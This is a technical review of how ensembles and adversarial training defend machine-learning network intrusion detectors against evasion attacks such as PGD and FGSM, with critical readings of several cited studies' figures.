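Ensembles commonly combine learners in one of three ways. In hard voting, each learner assigns a label and the ensemble uses the majority label. Soft voting averages the learners' scores. Stacking trains another classifier on the learners' outputs, so it can learn how much weight to give each one. If three learners give a record scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90 and the threshold is 0.5, hard voting passes it as benign by two votes to one, while soft voting flags it because the average is 0.60.

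If an altered record fools each of three learners independently with probability p, it fools the majority with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 0.6 the vote fails 64.8% of the time, which is worse than a single learner, but at p = 0.3 it fails 21.6% of the time, which is better. Adding learners widens both gaps. With nine, the vote fails 73% of the time at p = 0.6 and 10% at p = 0.3.

The improvement at p = 0.3 also depends on the learners failing on different records. If the same 30% of records evade all three, they also evade the vote, and the evasion rate stays at 30%. Voting therefore helps only when the learners usually resist evasion and make different mistakes.

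A stricter rule raises an alert if any member does. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras tested this rule, which requires a unanimous vote to let a record pass. With three independent learners at p = 0.3, 2.7% of altered records would pass. But if each learner wrongly flags 1% of benign traffic, this rule flags about 3%, compared with 0.03% for a majority vote.

Alatawi combined nine learners without adversarial training. The attack success rate was 0.60 against hard voting, 0.55 against soft voting and 0.52 against stacking. The nine members averaged 0.55 on their own, so voting did not improve resistance. LightGBM (0.25) and the multilayer perceptron (0.32) each resisted attacks better alone than any of the combinations did.

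The members' individual failure rates explain most of the ensemble's failure rate. Altered records fooled six of the nine members more than half the time, and one of those six was the surrogate. If the nine had failed independently at their individual rates, a majority would have been fooled about 64% of the time, close to the measured 60%.

Voting also exaggerates the differences between single attack functions. PGD and FGSM fooled most individual learners, and their ASR against the ensembles reached 0.98 and 0.95. JSMA and the version of Carlini-Wagner that limits the largest change to any feature fooled few learners, and their ASR was only 0.13 and 0.09 after voting.

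Debicha had found in 2023 that a majority vote did not stop transferred records. That ensemble combined a support vector machine, a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and linear discriminant analysis, all trained on different records from the surrogate. (Alatawi cites the published version of this experiment as evidence that ensembles improve robustness, but the thesis concludes that they can't.)

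### How Alatawi's ensemble reached 0.03

Alatawi then retrained the learners on ordinary records plus 820,903 altered ones, labelled as a third class, "adversarial". An altered record counts as a successful evasion only if the detector classifies it as normal, so either of the other two labels counts as a detection. LightGBM had the best Robustness Index after this training, and Alatawi built the final ensemble from many copies of it, using bagging and boosting.

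| Defence | Average ASR | PGD | FGSM | ZOO | Carlini-Wagner, largest change | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles without adversarial training | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Not stated | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Adversarially trained learners, average | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Adversarially trained LightGBM ensemble | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.98 |

Adversarial training lowered the learners' average ASR from 0.56 to 0.25, a reduction of about 55%. (Alatawi gives the reduction as 44.46%, but that is the share of the original ASR that remained.) The training worked best against PGD and FGSM, which had been the most dangerous attacks. But the largest-change version of Carlini-Wagner evaded the adversarially trained learners more often than it had evaded the ensembles without adversarial training.

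Most of the final improvement comes from adversarial training. It raised LightGBM's Robustness Index from 0.85 to 0.95, and the ensemble raised it only to 0.98. ZOO accounts for all of the remaining overall ASR of about 0.03, because its own ASR is 0.27 and each of the eight attack functions supplied the same number of test records.

Alatawi doesn't state how many false alarms the defended ensemble raises, but the other figures give an upper bound. Balanced accuracy is now the average recall over three classes, and the ensemble scored 0.98. Since its recall on altered records can't exceed 0.97, it flagged at most about 3% of benign records, or 5% allowing for rounding. LightGBM without the defence flagged about 6%, so the low ASR does not seem to come from flagging many more benign records.

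### Recognising the alteration

The altered test records came from the same surrogate and the same eight attack functions as the altered training records. Alatawi computed no new records against the defended detector. The 0.03 therefore measures how well the ensemble recognises the kinds of alteration it was trained on. An attacker who adapts to the defence might do much better.

Alatawi's second-stage classifier takes an altered record and predicts which attack function produced it. Its accuracy is 0.97, compared with 0.125 for guessing, and its F1-score is 1.00 for FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. These alterations therefore seem easy to recognise, probably because each function leaves distinctive traces in the record's values.

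FGSM's fixed step would leave an obvious trace in the altered records. If the largest packet count in the data is 1,234, a budget of 0.1 adds or removes 123.4 packets, and no real connection contains a fraction of a packet. A detector could learn to flag fractional counts without getting any better at recognising intrusions. An intruder who changed real packets would leave no fractional counts. Altering some benign records in the same way would test for this. If the ensemble labels them "adversarial" too, it is responding to the alteration.

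The second-stage classifier also recognises ZOO's records perfectly, although the first stage passed 27% of them as normal. The results differ because the second stage chooses only among the eight attack functions and doesn't have to distinguish altered intrusions from benign traffic.

Debicha tested a similar third class on five learners, using PGD to create the altered training records. After training, all five resisted transferred FGSM and PGD records better, and the decision tree and random forest detected the most. FGSM is close to a single step of PGD, so this test too mainly used alterations like those in training.

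### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and designs new alterations to defeat it. For Alatawi's ensemble, a tester would have to compute new records against the defended model. Because the model is built from trees, the tester would need a label-based search or an exact search like Zaro's. The tester would also have to search for records that the model labels "normal", since a record that moves from "adversarial" to "attack" still raises an alert.

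A fair test against an attacker without access to the detector would also be adaptive. The attacker could apply the same adversarial training to a surrogate and use it to generate new adversarial records. This keeps Alatawi's transfer setting but doesn't assume that attackers still use a surrogate built before the defence existed. In either test, the evaluator should report false alarms alongside ASR.

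Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, did run adaptive attacks, on a defence built from six varied classifiers. Instead of only taking a vote, their system also treats disagreement among the classifiers as a warning sign:

suspicion = α · uncertainty + β · disagreement + γ · distance

Uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, disagreement is the variance of the members' scores, and distance measures how far a record is from typical benign traffic. The weights add up to 1. The system uses the distance to estimate whether a record comes from a gradient-based attack function or one that shifts the traffic's statistics, then applies weights suited to that kind of attack.

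Against two adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the design, the system kept an accuracy of 94.4%, with an attack success rate of 4.2%. Its overall accuracy in the main tests was lower, at 84.8%. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack functions, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as they do. If the two accuracies cover comparable records, the adaptive attacks were weaker than the ordinary ones and are poor evidence of how the system would perform in the worst case. Olukola and Rahimi warn that testing against two attacks doesn't guarantee robustness.

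They also set the suspicion threshold to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered validation records. On a network with a million connections a day, that rate would produce about 100,000 false warnings daily unless another part of the system filtered them out.

Their results for adversarial training are much less encouraging than Alatawi's. Ensembles trained on PGD-generated records were 0.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. The tests included attack functions that shift the traffic's statistics, and training on PGD did little against them. Alatawi's learners had trained on all eight attack functions later used to test them, which probably explains much of the difference.

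In *SAGE*, Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) compared ten defences, four of them forms of adversarial training, against nine attack functions. No defence was best against all nine, so they trained a selector to choose a defence for each record. Its F1-score came within 3.8% of the score from always choosing the best defence. For the main test, they trained the selector on records altered at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1, then tested it against the same nine functions at other budgets. The selector is itself a classifier, so an adaptive attacker could try to make it choose the wrong defence.

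### Does training change which learner comes first?

In Alatawi's study, LightGBM has the highest Robustness Index both before and after adversarial training. The ranking of learners is less stable in two other studies.

Mukhef and colleagues compared boosted trees with a TabTransformer, a neural network for tabular data that uses attention to represent each categorical feature in the context of the others. They used version 2 of the NF-UQ-NIDS dataset, which has 76 million records and 43 features. The attack functions had to meet constraints such as leaving protocols unchanged and keeping counts as whole numbers. The researchers also tested "certified trees", which are ensembles trained to be easy to certify.

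| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | ASR, white-box, ε = 0.5 | ASR, black-box, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 99.2% | 35% | 22% |
| XGBoost | 99.3% | 33% | 20% |
| TabTransformer | 99.1% | 27% | 16% |
| Certified trees | Not given | 18% | 10% |
| TabTransformer, adversarially trained | 98.9% | 15% | 8% |

The TabTransformer had a lower attack success rate than LightGBM and XGBoost even without adversarial training. Adversarial training widened that gap and made the TabTransformer harder to evade than the certified trees, which had been the hardest. Its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but the study gives no false-alarm rate. The study didn't adversarially train LightGBM or XGBoost, so it doesn't show that the TabTransformer benefits more from this training than they would.

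There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. The study defines certified accuracy as the share of all test records that are both certified and correctly classified, so it can't exceed the share that are certified. Yet at ε = 0.5 the study reports a certified accuracy of 93.5% and a certified share of 88.5%. LightGBM's 90% accuracy under attack is compatible with its white-box ASR of 35% only if at most about 29% of the test records are malicious, but 67% of the records in the full dataset are. The table is therefore weak evidence for choosing a TabTransformer.

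Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, give results for six learners before and after training. They trained on records from JSMA, PGD and the momentum iterative method (a variant of PGD that carries over part of each previous step), then tested on FGSM. The table shows F1-scores on FGSM's records, before and after adversarial training:

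| Learner | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.29 → 0.71 | 0.11 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.31 → 0.64 | 0.13 → 0.30 | 0.09 → 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.55 → 0.92 | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.36 → 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 0.32 → 0.85 | 0.17 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.46 |
| Support vector machine | 0.20 → 0.45 | 0.12 → 0.25 | 0.06 → 0.08 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.05 → 0.67 | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.06 → 0.29 |
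| Vote of the first four | 0.45 → 0.93 | 0.21 → 0.35 | 0.19 → 0.99 |

Before adversarial training, nearest neighbours ranked first among the single learners on all three datasets. Afterwards they still ranked first on two, but the decision tree overtook them on CICIDS2017. The lower rankings changed more; on UNSW-NB15, for example, the decision tree rose from fifth to second.

Accuracy is a poor guide here, and ranking by it moves naive Bayes from last to first on NSL-KDD and logistic regression from last to first on CICIDS2017. On CICIDS2017, FGSM's changes raised the accuracy of naive Bayes from 70% to 80%, probably because it stopped detecting intrusions and called everything benign. Its F1-score of 0.059 is what a classifier would get by doing that, if 80% of the records are benign and the score averages over fifteen classes.

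As the arithmetic predicts, the vote did worse than nearest neighbours alone on every dataset before adversarial training, when most members were easy to fool, and better than any single learner afterwards. The jump to 0.99 on CICIDS2017 is hard to believe, though, because the four members scored between 0.46 and 0.56. A vote could gain that much only if its members almost never made mistakes on the same records.

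Some of these gains may come from test data leaking into training. Haroon and Ali appear to have made their altered training records from the test set, so the learners may have trained on near-copies of the records they were later tested on. That could explain why the voting ensemble's accuracy on unaltered NSL-KDD records rose from 80% to 93% after adversarial training, whereas Debicha found a slight fall. NSL-KDD's official test set contains types of intrusion that its training set lacks, so training on near-copies of test records would help a lot. The changes in rank may therefore reflect how well each learner memorized those records. Repeating the experiment with altered records made only from the training set would show which changes remain.
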